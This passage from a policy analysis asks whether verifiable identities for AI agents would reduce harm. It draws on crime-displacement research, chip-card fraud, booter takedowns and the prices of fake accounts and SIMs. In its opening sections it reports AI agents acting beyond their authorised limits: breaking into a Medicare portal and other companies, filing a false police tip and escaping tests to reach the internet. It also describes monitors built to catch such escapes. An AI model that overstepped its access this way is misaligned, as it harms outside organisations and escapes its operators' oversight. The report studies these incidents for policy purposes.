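| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days |
| Anthropic's three incidents | About three months for the earliest | 3 days |
| Hugging Face | About a week | Hugging Face already knew |

For the incidents in the first three rows, the operator traced the agent by searching its own records. The search was late mainly because nobody had started it sooner. Once Anthropic looked, it found three incidents in a day.

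Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which the company didn't find until August because its July review had overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely. A website owner could much more easily search their own logs for one company's signature, without relying on the agent's operator to search thoroughly.

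### Several complaints about one agent

In Chan and colleagues' example of a malfunctioning agent, several services report the same ID to the company running it. The Medicare agent followed a similar pattern, since it tried one agency's data before breaking into another's portal. If both agencies had noticed and reported the same ID, OpenAI could have connected the complaints and looked at that run in June.

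The four runs that broke into one company don't fit the example as well. Chan and colleagues propose giving each run its own identifier, so the company might have seen four apparently unrelated agents. The other information in their IDs, such as the name of the company running the agent or past incidents involving any version of the same system, would have been more useful. Being able to shut down one run does little good if that run is already over and the same test is about to start again.

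The records behind an ID also have to be kept long enough to investigate a complaint. Chan and colleagues mention that storage capacity could limit how long an ID remains accessible after an agent stops running. If OpenAI had kept its records for only 30 days, a complaint from Services Australia in August would have identified OpenAI, but the company might not have been able to find the run that caused the breach.

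Identification can reduce this kind of harm most directly, because an operator who learns of it usually wants to stop the agent. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Bot Mutiny reports that in October Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Anthropic had no reason to move the same agent to a self-hosted model and carry on, but someone who uses a hosted model for crime, like the people in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), does.

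Operators who comply aren't trying to hide, so a contact address in each request would provide much of the benefit of identifying their agents, even without a signature. The signature mainly protects against impostors, who could otherwise put OpenAI's address on their own attacks and overwhelm its security team with false complaints.

An operator may want to stop a misbehaving agent without wanting to publicise what it did. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year. If outsiders could check an agent's identity, they would have some evidence of their own, but only about visits to their own systems.

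### Response more than prevention

Faster tracing prevents only the harm that an agent would have done after someone traced it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a malfunctioning agent does 10 units of harm at once and 1 more unit each day until its operator stops it. If faster tracing lets the operator stop it after two days instead of ten, the total falls from 20 units to 12. If the agent finishes within an hour, the total is 10 even if the operator hears about it that afternoon.

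The false police tip was a single submission, and the harmful software package was available for about an hour, so quicker tracing would have prevented little of the direct harm from either. It could have prevented more at Hugging Face, where the attack lasted for days, and at the company that Claude broke into in four separate runs. It could also have let Services Australia fix its portal sooner.

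Operators can prevent more by stopping an agent before it acts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It works even if the website doesn't know whose agent it is. Like *h*, the fraction *a* should exclude harm that monitoring would have prevented, so *a* is smaller for a careful operator than for a careless one.

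Some of the worst incidents happened while the operator had turned off its usual protections. Anderson notes that OpenAI deliberately disabled monitoring in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the break-ins it found in July. An identity requirement could still be useful as a backup, but better control of these tests would have done more to prevent the harm.

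### What the incidents say about the size of *A*

These incidents show that some serious harm comes from agents whose operators would comply. They can't be used to estimate what share of harm is accidental, because they come mostly from a few organisations that test unusually capable models, often with safeguards turned off, and that later searched their records and published what they found.

The rates of unauthorised behaviour in tests are hard to interpret because the tests differed and the organisations counted different things. Anthropic's July review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while roughly one in five of AISI's runs with Mythos 5 led to unauthorised actions affecting outsiders. Neither rate is much evidence of how shopping or customer-service agents behave in ordinary use.

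Deliberate misuse probably still causes most of the harm. The known direct damage from these accidents was mostly limited, whereas the extortionist whom Anthropic caught in 2025 had stolen data from at least 17 organisations. But accidental breaches can also expose sensitive data, and the Medicare agent might have done much more damage if the portal had held patient records.

Agents run by ordinary businesses may cause many accidents that nobody has counted. A small company whose agent harasses customers or floods another firm with faulty requests is unlikely to have a security team reviewing every run. It may learn of the problem only from a complaint, and the people affected can complain only if they know whose agent it is. So identification could help more with these accidents than with the well-known ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, if small companies sign their agents' requests and answer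 the complaints.

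## Whether blocked abusers stop or move elsewhere

When a provider suspends an agent used for fraud, the user can open another account, try another company's model, run an open-weight model on their own hardware, go back to working by hand, or give up. These choices determine *d* (the share of blocked abuse that moves) and *e* (how harmful it is after moving, relative to before) in the calculation of net harm. Criminologists have studied the same problem for burglary, robbery and drug dealing, and computer scientists have studied it for a market that sells cyberattacks to people with little technical skill.

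### Kinds of displacement

CREST Research's *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures* distinguishes six kinds of displacement. The examples in the table involve a hypothetical person who uses a hosted agent to test stolen cards.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | They open an account with a provider in another country |
| Time | They wait until the provider stops looking for their pattern of purchases |
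| Target | They test cards at a shop that doesn't check signatures |
| Method | They replace the hosted model with one on their own hardware |
| Type of crime | They give up card testing and send scam messages |
| Offender | They stop, and somebody else takes up the opportunity |

Security measures can change who commits an offence, and that change is easy to miss. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing checks or supplying access cards, according to CREST Research. An identity requirement for agents could similarly create demand for verified customers who will lend out their agents.

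Prevention can also have the opposite side effect, reducing crime in places or against victims that received no added protection. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the example of the Kirkholt housing estate, where burglaries fell across the whole estate and not just in the homes that received extra protection. In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd explain that offenders are unsure how far the new risk extends and overestimate how much less worthwhile the crime has become.

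### What crime-prevention studies found

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks and cameras to make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding without trying to reform anyone. The evaluations contained more than 570 checks for displacement, where crime shifts elsewhere, or diffusion, where the benefits spread beyond the measures' targets. Two reviewers independently coded each check, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Guerette and Bowers found signs of displacement in 26% of the checks and of diffusion in 27%.

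The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports that crime appeared to move to another place in 23% of the checks for that type of displacement, to another target in 33% and to another time in 36%. Offenders appeared to change method in 22%, but that figure is based on only 49 checks, compared with 272 for a change of place. Switching from a hosted model to a self-hosted one is a change of method, so the evidence is thin on the kind of displacement that matters most here.

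Guerette and Bowers could compare displaced crime with the original reduction in crime for 13 of the studies, and on average the displaced crime was smaller. That average doesn't show how often displacement cancelled the reduction. An older review by Eck, which the Center summarises, gives a closer indication. Of 33 studies, 30 found little or no displacement and three found a substantial amount.

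CREST Research's later review covers studies published up to March 2021. Of 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 (55%) found some, and of 33 that looked for diffusion, 30 (91%) found it. These percentages aren't directly comparable with Guerette and Bowers's because CREST Research counted studies, while Guerette and Bowers counted checks, and one study often contains several. With between five and six checks per study and a 26% chance of finding displacement on each, about 80% of studies would find some if the checks were independent. They aren't independent, but the calculation shows that the higher figure of 55% doesn't mean displacement has become more common.

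Reviews of policing and other measures aimed at particular places reach similar conclusions. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of areas larger than the usual crime hot spot and also finds that displacement was uncommon. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024), an overview of 17 systematic reviews, finds no substantial displacement to nearby areas.

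These results refute the claim that blocked crime always moves, but they don't give a value for *d*. The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. So little crime moves partly because offenders prefer places they know, and a burglar who loses one street has to learn the risks of another. But someone using an agent can switch providers without traveling. The Center also acknowledges that researchers may miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or take up crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

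In one of the Center's cases, new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and there was no evidence of a shift to a range of other crimes. This is encouraging, though a cheque fraudster in Sweden probably had fewer alternatives than someone with an AI agent has now.

### Chip cards and online fraud

Payment cards are a closer technical comparison. A thief can copy the fixed data on a magnetic stripe onto a blank card. A chip uses a secret key to produce a new code for each purchase, much as an agent signs each request, so copied data is of little use at a terminal that requires the chip. The chip does not protect against someone typing a stolen card number into a website.

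The usual account is that chips stopped counterfeiting and fraud moved online. In 2015, when the US switched to chips, counterfeiting made up 44% of US card fraud and fraudulent use of card numbers 39%, according to Federal Reserve figures in Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting’s Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud*. SecurityWeek cites Visa's figure that counterfeit cases fell 70% between December 2015 and September 2017 as shops upgraded their terminals. It also reports that fraudsters shifted to online purchases and other kinds of fraud.

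Data on US debit cards complicate this account. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found no immediate surge in fraud on purchases made without the physical card, unlike in many other countries. The US rate rose gradually over a decade. On networks that authorise and settle a payment in a single message, it rose from 2.1 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in 2013 to 8.5 in 2015, just before the switch to chips, according to Kansas City Fed figures. It rose by less than 3 basis points over the next two years, then declined until 2019. Much of the increase therefore came too early for chips to have caused it.

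Hayashi suggests that US fraudsters may have had little reason to move. Cards still had magnetic stripes, so criminals could keep copying them and using the copies in shops. Hayashi's *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (2025) reports that on networks using two messages per payment, the counterfeit fraud rate had not declined since the switch. Visa's 70% fall covers a shorter period and counts cases, so both findings can be true. Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (2026) shows that the overall rate of in-person fraud on two-message networks fell between 2021 and 2023, while fraud without the card kept rising on both kinds of network.

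Unsigned requests are the equivalent of the magnetic stripe for agents. If a shop accepts unsigned agents on the same terms as signed ones, a card tester who loses a signed agent can return to the same shop without a signature. Researchers would then find no displacement to other shops, but only because the requirement had blocked nothing. A low *d* is therefore good news only if *h*, the fraction of hosted abuse that identification blocks, is reasonably high.

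The switch to chip cards also reduced losses from in-person fraud for the banks that issued the cards on the two-message networks, but raised them for merchants and cardholders. Services that check agents' identities could likewise protect themselves while smaller sites absorb more of the abuse.

In the UK, banks later added checks to online purchases too, such as one-time passcodes for risky transactions. Which? reports that these deterred card fraudsters only briefly, and that cases rose by 13% in 2025 to a record 3.2 million. Losses from remote purchases rose by 3%, to £423.5 million, according to industry figures in Computer Weekly. The average loss per case therefore fell by about 9%, to roughly £130. Fraudsters may have settled for smaller purchases that attract fewer checks, which would put *e* below 1, but one year's figures aren't enough to show this.

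### Police action against attacks for hire

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. A booter resembles a hosted agent in that the customer needs little skill and no equipment, and can quickly find another supplier. The main difference is that booters sell abuse, while most companies that host agents want to stop it.

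Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured how attacks changed after police and others intervened. They used records from decoy machines that attackers try to exploit and the running totals that booters advertise. They used a statistical model to predict, from the trend and the season, how many attacks would have happened each week without the intervention, and took the shortfall from that prediction as the estimated effect. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, applied a similar method to a larger campaign that began in December 2022.

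| Action | Estimated fall in attacks worldwide | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a hacking forum, closes its booter market (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 domains (December 2022) | 20% to 40% | At most about 6 weeks |
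| Police seize 13 domains (May 2023) | No clear effect | – |

These estimates are uncertain because other things happened at the same time. Attacks often dip around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat their figure for December 2022 as an upper bound. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), a separate study of the December 2018 seizures, also found only a temporary reduction.

Many customers moved to booters that survived. Before December 2018 there were three large booters and many small ones. The FBI then closed two of the large ones, and the third ended up with about 60% of a recovering market. Small booters gained less, and Collier and colleagues note that a sudden influx of customers can overwhelm them. Attack methods also seemed to change. From March 2019, attacks of the kind recorded by the decoys levelled off while booters' own totals kept growing, which Collier and colleagues attribute to a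 move towards networks of hijacked machines. Researchers with only the decoy data would have overestimated the effect of the seizures.

In December 2022, police took about half of all working booters offline. Of the 48 they targeted, 25 came back, usually at a nearly identical address. Half of those returned within 19 hours, but the revived sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the originals. All 11 booters that police targeted the following May returned, half of them within 42 hours.

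Police redirected the seized booters' web addresses to a page that Vu and colleagues ran, which let the researchers observe some of the customers. About 653,000 internet addresses visited the page. A quarter of them tried several seized booters, so at least a quarter of users probably knew of alternatives already. Only about 2% of visits came through a public proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, which suggests that most users had little technical skill.

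Visits stayed low, but attacks returned to normal within weeks. Vu and colleagues suggest that new booters took over, or that users found other services and methods. Another possible explanation is that a few heavy users cause most of the attacks. Suppose 90 casual customers launch one attack a month each, and ten committed customers launch 50 each. If every casual customer quits and every committed one moves to another service, 90% of the users have quit but about 85% of the attacks continue. A provider that measured *d* by counting returning users would badly underestimate it.

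The duration of these effects gives a rough estimate of displacement. A 32% fall that lasts ten weeks and then vanishes prevents about 6% of a year's attacks, compared with 32% if it lasted all year. About 81% of the potential benefit is lost, which happens to equal *d*·*e* in the sceptical case. If the effect lasts six weeks, the loss is 88%.

However, a single raid is limited evidence about a rule that applies every day. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing while those on US targets continued to rise, and UK growth resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues think the campaign kept new users from starting, and people who never start have no habit to take elsewhere. Continuous identification could discourage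 newcomers in the same way, an effect that would not show up in a study of banned accounts alone.

A measure may stop working when it is repeated. The May 2023 seizures came less than five months after the previous ones and had almost no effect, perhaps because the people still using booters were the most committed.

### What makes a move more likely

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's evidence guide lists three main influences on displacement: how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether suitable opportunities are nearby. For someone who has lost access to a hosted agent, these three factors depend largely on what they were using it for.

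Switching to another host is easy. Much agent software works with several models, so a blocked abuser may need only a new account and changed settings. Running a capable model on their own hardware takes more money and skill, so most abusers who move will probably try another host first, where a second provider may catch them. Only those who move to a self-hosted model, or to a host that protects its customers, leave *H* for *S*.

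How much quality an abuser loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on the task. The switch sets back someone using agents to break into networks by about half a year of progress. Scam messages would be almost as good as before, so the scammer's main difficulty is the trouble of switching.

Small inconveniences can strongly affect what abusers do. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS, a booter that lost the ability to take PayPal payments. Only 11% of the customers who had used PayPal switched to Bitcoin. The other 89% didn't necessarily stop, since they may have paid another booter, but most didn't learn a new payment system to keep a service they already liked. Many casual abusers of hosted agents would probably be just as unwilling to set up a graphics processor.

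Strong motivation makes blocked abusers more likely to move elsewhere. The Center expects people who offend for money to look for other crimes that pay similarly, and it expects career criminals to look harder than opportunists. A teenager who used an agent to harass a classmate might stop after a suspension, but someone who pays the rent with refund fraud has a strong reason to replace the agent the same day.

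These differences make a single value of *d* or *e* misleading. The example below uses invented numbers to divide 100 units of blocked harm among three groups.

| Group | Blocked harm | Share that moves | Harmfulness after moving | Harm that returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual abusers | 50 | 20% | 0.5 | 5 |
| People who live from fraud | 40 | 80% | 0.9 | 28.8 |
| A small, highly committed group | 10 | 100% | 2 | 20 |
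| Total | 100 | | | 53.8 |

In this example, blocking prevents a net 46.2 units of harm, even though moving makes the committed group twice as harmful. That group's share of total harm rises from 10% to 37%. Blocking would do more harm than good only if moving made the group more than about 6.6 times as harmful.

*Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that a similar shift among booters, from easy tools for teenagers and gamers to niche services for committed criminals, would be a win in itself. That conclusion is less secure for agents, because a committed booter customer can knock more websites offline, but a committed attacker with a capable self-hosted model might do kinds of damage that casual abusers never could.

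### Moving from a hosted agent to an open-weight model

Google's findings about the Russian group APT28 and the criminal tool Xanthorox are only indirect evidence on whether blocked abusers move elsewhere. Google's account doesn't indicate that another provider had blocked APT28 before the group used an open-weight model. Xanthorox was marketed as a private, self-hosted AI, which suggests that some criminals want to avoid outside hosts, but it doesn't show that providers had suspended any of them.

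Google's discovery that Xanthorox relied on commercial AI services could produce a small diffusion of benefits. A criminal who buys an "uncensored" model usually can't check what the seller is running, and now has reason to suspect that a large AI company can see the requests. The National Crime Agency deliberately created this kind of doubt by setting up fake booters, and Vu and colleagues found users warning each other about them. Signature checks would create less doubt, because an abuser can send an unsigned agent to a shop and see whether it is turned away.

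Measuring *d* directly would require following the same abusers after a ban. A provider that suspends a scammer could give other hosts the phone numbers, bank details and distinctive phrases from the scam, and each host could search its logs for them over the following months. The matches would show the minimum number of abusers who moved between hosts. Those who didn't reappear would have stopped, changed their details or moved to hardware that no host can search. Victims' complaints could help to separate these possibilities. If victims still report the same bank account after the scam disappears from every host's logs, the scammer has probably switched to a self-hosted model or gone back to working without AI.

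## Which attackers an identity requirement deters

Commodity abusers use cheap, repeatable methods on many targets and make a small profit on each, so the price of an identity, divided by the number of attempts it lasts, matters most to them. It will have little effect on sophisticated attackers, who have the skill, money and patience to get past a specific defence. How much harm comes from each group largely determines *s*, the fraction of harm from unidentified attackers that identification prevents.

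### Thin margins and large gains

Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, distinguishes scalable attacks from targeted ones by how the attacker's costs grow. In a scalable attack, reaching twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), someone already equipped to send five million phishing emails can send ten million for almost the same money. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so reaching twice as many people costs twice as much.

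The reward from either kind of attack is:

**Reward = N × Y × V**

Here *N* is the number of people attacked, *Y* is the share who fall for the attack, and *V* is the average amount taken from each victim.

Herley describes a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, or less than a thousandth of a cent per email. If the campaign cost as much as it earned, the same money would pay for an hour of minimum-wage work on each of 386 targets. To earn $2,800 from those targets, an attacker would need *Y* × *V*, the average earnings per target, to be about 900,000 times as large.

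Personalising the message raises *Y*, but not nearly enough. Herley cites research in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72%, or 4.5 times as many, fell for personalised ones. The targeted attacker therefore has to identify people who have far more to steal than average.

Suppose an identity costs $0.50 and a service blocks it after 100 attempts, so each attempt costs an extra $0.005. A spammer who was making $0.002 per attempt now loses $0.003 and has no reason to continue. Someone attempting a $50,000 fraud pays the same $0.005. Even if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the identities cost $5 per successful fraud.

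The spammer could become profitable again by making each identity last longer. At 250 attempts per identity they would break even, and at 1,000 they would keep three quarters of their original profit. How quickly a service detects abuse therefore matters as much as the price of an identity. The spam campaign Herley discusses earned so little that a $0.50 identity would have had to last 62,500 emails to pay for itself.

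Many attackers fall between these extremes. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that attackers usually can't tell in advance which targets will pay off. In one of his examples, one person in 10,000 is a viable target and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, so the attacker has to choose targets by a feature 500 times as common among viable targets as among everyone else.

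An identity requirement would make it harder to choose targets profitably. If a success earns $100 and each attempt costs $5, one attempt in 20 has to succeed for the attacker to break even. If identities add another $5 per attempt, one in ten has to succeed, and the feature the attacker uses to pick targets must be 1,000 times as common among viable ones. The attacker might stay in business but would have to leave the less promising targets alone, so the requirement would protect some people even if it drove no attacker out.

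Identification can also deter attackers by exposing them to the police or a lawsuit. But an attacker can avoid much of that risk by buying an identity registered to someone else, so the price of such an identity sets a rough upper limit on this kind of deterrence too.

### What a fake account costs

Fake accounts on ordinary websites are the nearest equivalent to fake agent identities, and researchers have tracked their prices for more than a decade. Many websites ask new users for a phone number and text them a code, so opening each account requires access to a phone.

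The most detailed study of how phone verification affects abusers is *Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*, by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues (2014). Over ten months they bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts on the black market. They also examined a random sample of 300,000 phone-verified accounts that Google had disabled for abuse. Merchants charged $85 to $500 per thousand accounts, 10 to 100 times the price of accounts without phone verification. All the accounts in the first purchase worked on delivery, but Google disabled 68% of them within a month.

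The price then fell by 30% to 40% when merchants found a way to get phone numbers almost free. They solved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, to get a number from a free texting service. They used it to claim five forwarding numbers from Google Voice and registered five Google accounts with each, so one CAPTCHA produced 25 accounts. Hired solvers charged about $0.70 per thousand CAPTCHAs, so the phone numbers cost merchants roughly three thousandths of a cent per account.

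In January Google blocked the numbers that merchants were getting this way, limited other internet phone numbers to one account each, and restricted some Indian and Indonesian phone companies. The price rose back to its earlier level, and the phone company behind 80% of the accounts in the first purchase was behind only 12% of those the researchers bought in April. The timing suggests that Google's action raised the price, but the study had no comparison market and can't separate the effects of the several rules Google changed at once. It also doesn't show how many buyers gave up when the price rose.

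Thomas and colleagues also found that abusers typically had access to a phone number for less than an hour, compared with a month for ordinary users. A service could therefore expose many abusers with borrowed numbers by checking the numbers again a week later. A service that deals with agents could similarly ask operators to renew their proof of identity.

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index provides more recent prices, collected daily from vendors of text-message verifications for more than 500 platforms. Its *Methodology* puts the typical price at around 50 cents and explains that the average gives more weight to vendors' larger stocks. Prices vary greatly between countries. In the year to July 2025, the average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the US, $0.10 in the UK and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed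 across hundreds of online platforms* (2025).

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. Comparing countries can't separate these causes from each other or from differences in demand. Demand does affect prices. Across 61 national elections, the price of verifying an account in the month before the vote rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The index also measures only vendors' asking prices and stock, not their sales or the harm buyers do.

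A cheap verification may not work. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%, mostly because platforms have learned to recognise virtual numbers. If buyers had to pay for failures, a 10-cent verification that worked 21% of the time would cost 48 cents per success.

An attacker can often avoid countries where verifying an account is expensive. Someone can register a Facebook account in Russia and use it to post about US politics, and most readers won't notice. On WhatsApp and Telegram the phone number is visible, so an account posing as local needs a local number. Verification costs $1.02 on average for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.08 for Meta accounts. If websites accept agent identities from any country on equal terms, attackers will buy them wherever they are cheapest,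 so a strict issuer in Japan won't raise their costs.

Stricter identity checks make it more expensive to buy a way past them. According to Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap full identity packs undermine biometric security*, a set of stolen British identity details sells for $30 to $35, while a cryptocurrency account that has already passed verification sells for $200 to $400. The figures come from the anti-money-laundering project AMLTRIX, which interprets the difference as the price of getting past a live check of the applicant.

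The table applies these prices to the spammer who makes $0.002 per attempt.

| What the attacker buys | Price | Attempts it must last for the spammer to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Text-message verification, UK | $0.10 | 50 |
| Text-message verification, US | $0.26 | 130 |
| Text-message verification, Japan | $4.93 | 2,465 |
| Verified cryptocurrency account | $200 to $400 | 100,000 to 200,000 |

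A phone check at British prices stops this spammer only if the service blocks each account within 50 attempts. An identity as expensive as the cryptocurrency account would stop almost any spam, but it would cost less than 1% of the proceeds of a $50,000 fraud.

The UK's new ban on SIM farms, devices that hold five or more SIM cards and can send texts in large numbers, may provide better evidence than comparisons between countries. Jackson (2026), in *Vodafone UK and NCA help police smash criminal SIM farm networks*, reports that the ban took effect in November 2026. If verifications become more expensive in the UK but not in similar countries, the ban will be a likely cause.

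### When everyone has to be identified

South Korea tried a much broader requirement in 2007, when it made people verify their real names before commenting on large websites. The government wanted to reduce libel, false rumours and abuse after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments. According to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012), the rule applied to sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day, and Facebook and Twitter were exempt.

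The measured effect was small. According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), the communications regulator found that malicious comments fell from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, a relative decrease of about 6%. Swearing and slander also became less common, but only among some groups of users.

These before-and-after comparisons can't separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes, such as stricter moderation or a calmer news year. They also miss abuse that moved to exempt websites, and a change in the percentage could come from a change in the number of polite comments. The results are therefore compatible with no effect, or with a moderate effect on people who posted without much thought. *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) judged the policy a partial success, partly because the public continued to support it.

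The economics of spam gives little reason to expect a large effect here. Users had to verify their identity only once, and could then post any number of insults with no further effort. Most people who post insults aren't trying to make a profit either. The law had to work mainly through fear of exposure, which also affected legitimate speakers.

The Constitutional Court struck the law down on 23 August 2012. All eight judges agreed that it undermined free speech because fear of punishment discouraged people from voicing dissent (Lee, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*, 2012). The court also saw no evidence that the law had achieved its goals (The Next Web, *South Korea scraps law requiring use of real names online*, 2012). But in 2022 the same court upheld a real-name requirement for public institutions' message boards by five votes to four (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules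 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

Collecting identities also created a new target for criminals. Global Voices links the real-name system to a breach that exposed personal information about more than 35 million Koreans, over half the population. An agent identity scheme that stored every operator's documents would carry a similar risk, which belongs in *F*, the new harm the scheme causes. A breach could also make the scheme less of a deterrent, since attackers could use the stolen documents to pose as other people.

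Many countries require people to show identification before using a SIM card. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) states that there was no empirical evidence that this directly reduces crime. GSMA has an interest in the answer because it represents mobile operators, which have to carry out the checks. The lack of evidence also doesn't show that registration has no effect, especially when few people have looked for one with a suitable comparison.

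The figures that governments and critics cite are mostly too crude to settle the question:

- **The Philippines.** Police recorded 42.9% less cybercrime after registration came fully into force, according to Manila Bulletin's *SIM card registration works*. The figure compares one period with another, so it could also reflect changes in reporting or in policing.
- **Mexico.** Extortion rose by 40% during the three years before the government repealed its registration rules, according to Cerillion's *From anonymity to accountability*. It might have risen even more without them.
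- **Nigeria.** PRNigeria's *Rising Insecurity Raises Questions Over Effectiveness of Nigeria’s NIN-SIM Policy* cites more than 4,700 kidnapping victims between 2024 and 2025, although the country ties SIM cards to national identity numbers. The number doesn't show how many kidnappings there would have been otherwise.

Kidnapping and extortion are also poor tests of whether a higher cost deters commodity abusers, because a kidnapper who expects a large ransom can easily afford a stolen or fraudulently registered SIM. Scam texts would be a better test, because scammers depend on sending large numbers of messages cheaply. A useful study would compare the change in scam texts per phone user in countries that introduced SIM registration with the change over the same period in similar countries that didn't. It would need to account for governments introducing registration because crime was already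 rising.

Registration alone doesn't limit how many SIM cards one person can get. India now caps the number at nine, or six in some regions, and phone companies had until 30 November 2026 to introduce real-time checks (Kapoor, 2026, *New SIM rules come into effect that blocks excess mobile connections*). Under a cap of nine, a scammer who wants 10,000 numbers needs the identities of at least 1,112 people. This is probably harder than registering all 10,000 cards under one name, though that depends on how easily the scammer can buy or borrow identities. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* warns that registration can create a black market in stolen and fraudulently registered cards.

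### Whether AI blurs the division

Herley's division assumes that personal attention to a victim takes a person's time. An AI agent can read a victim's emails and write a convincing message in minutes, so a commodity abuser may be able to use methods that were once practical only against valuable targets.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, tested this with half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. Conventional software found just over 300 passwords, and almost a third of its results were wrong. A language model found more than 600, and under 5% of its results were wrong. A model also discovered, without human help, that an executive was having an affair with another employee, information a criminal could use for blackmail.

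The conventional search cost $1.50. The cheapest language models cost roughly $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee, compared with about $7.25 for the hour of human work in Herley's example. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues considered some of their attacks still too expensive for wide use, but expected falling prices to change that. They also thought models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws. Models have improved a great deal since, as the open-weight GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

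An identity requirement could become less effective if agents make it cheaper to tailor messages to each target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the spammer from the earlier example pays an agent an extra $0.01 to tailor each message, and each tailored message brings in $0.05. The spammer then makes $0.04 per attempt, or $0.035 after paying for identities. The requirement that made generic spam unprofitable reduces the profit from tailored spam by only an eighth, so it gives spammers another reason to switch to tailored messages.

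This advantage may not last. Herley argues that automating an attack turns whatever it steals into a commodity, because many attackers compete for the same victims and sell the same stolen goods. If anyone can run tailored scams, people will become more suspicious and stolen passwords will become cheaper. Profits per attempt could then fall so low that the price of an identity matters again. Nobody knows how quickly this would happen, and victims could lose a lot of money in the meantime.

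AI may increase attacks most among people whom an identity requirement can still affect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a model to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers and attempts in several scenarios. It predicts the largest increases in phishing and data breaches by less capable groups, and fewer attacks by the most capable espionage groups when they use the best AI.

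Criminals' use of AI has so far been less dramatic than the laboratory results. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites OpenAI's reports that attackers often add AI to older methods rather than gain entirely new abilities, and it concludes that the immediate danger is larger and more believable campaigns. It also warns that a small company can now receive a tailored attack even if it isn't a valuable target on its own.

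AI gives an inexperienced attacker skill, but not necessarily money or patience. Someone who can now break into a small company with an agent's help may still give up when a service blocks their first few identities. However, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) predicts that AI will make attacks harder to trace, which will encourage more people to attempt them. That would weaken the part of deterrence that depends on fear of exposure.

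AI could also make fake identities cheaper. PYMNTS's *Fraudsters Build Synthetic Identities That Fool Traditional KYC Checks* reports that criminals combine real details, such as a stolen social security number, with invented ones, and that AI tools make the results cheaper to produce and more convincing. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that sellers offer complete synthetic identities for as little as $200. Buyers don't need to know how to make one, and LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *The Dark Web Revealed* (2026) found beginners' fraud tutorials on sale alongside bank accounts ready to pass identity checks.

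It is harder to establish how much of this is due to AI. US losses on unsecured credit from synthetic identities rose from $1.8 billion in 2020 to $2.94 billion in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026*. That is an increase of about 10% a year, but the figures don't separate AI from other causes, such as a larger supply of stolen data. They also come from research involving Mitek Systems, which sells identity checks.

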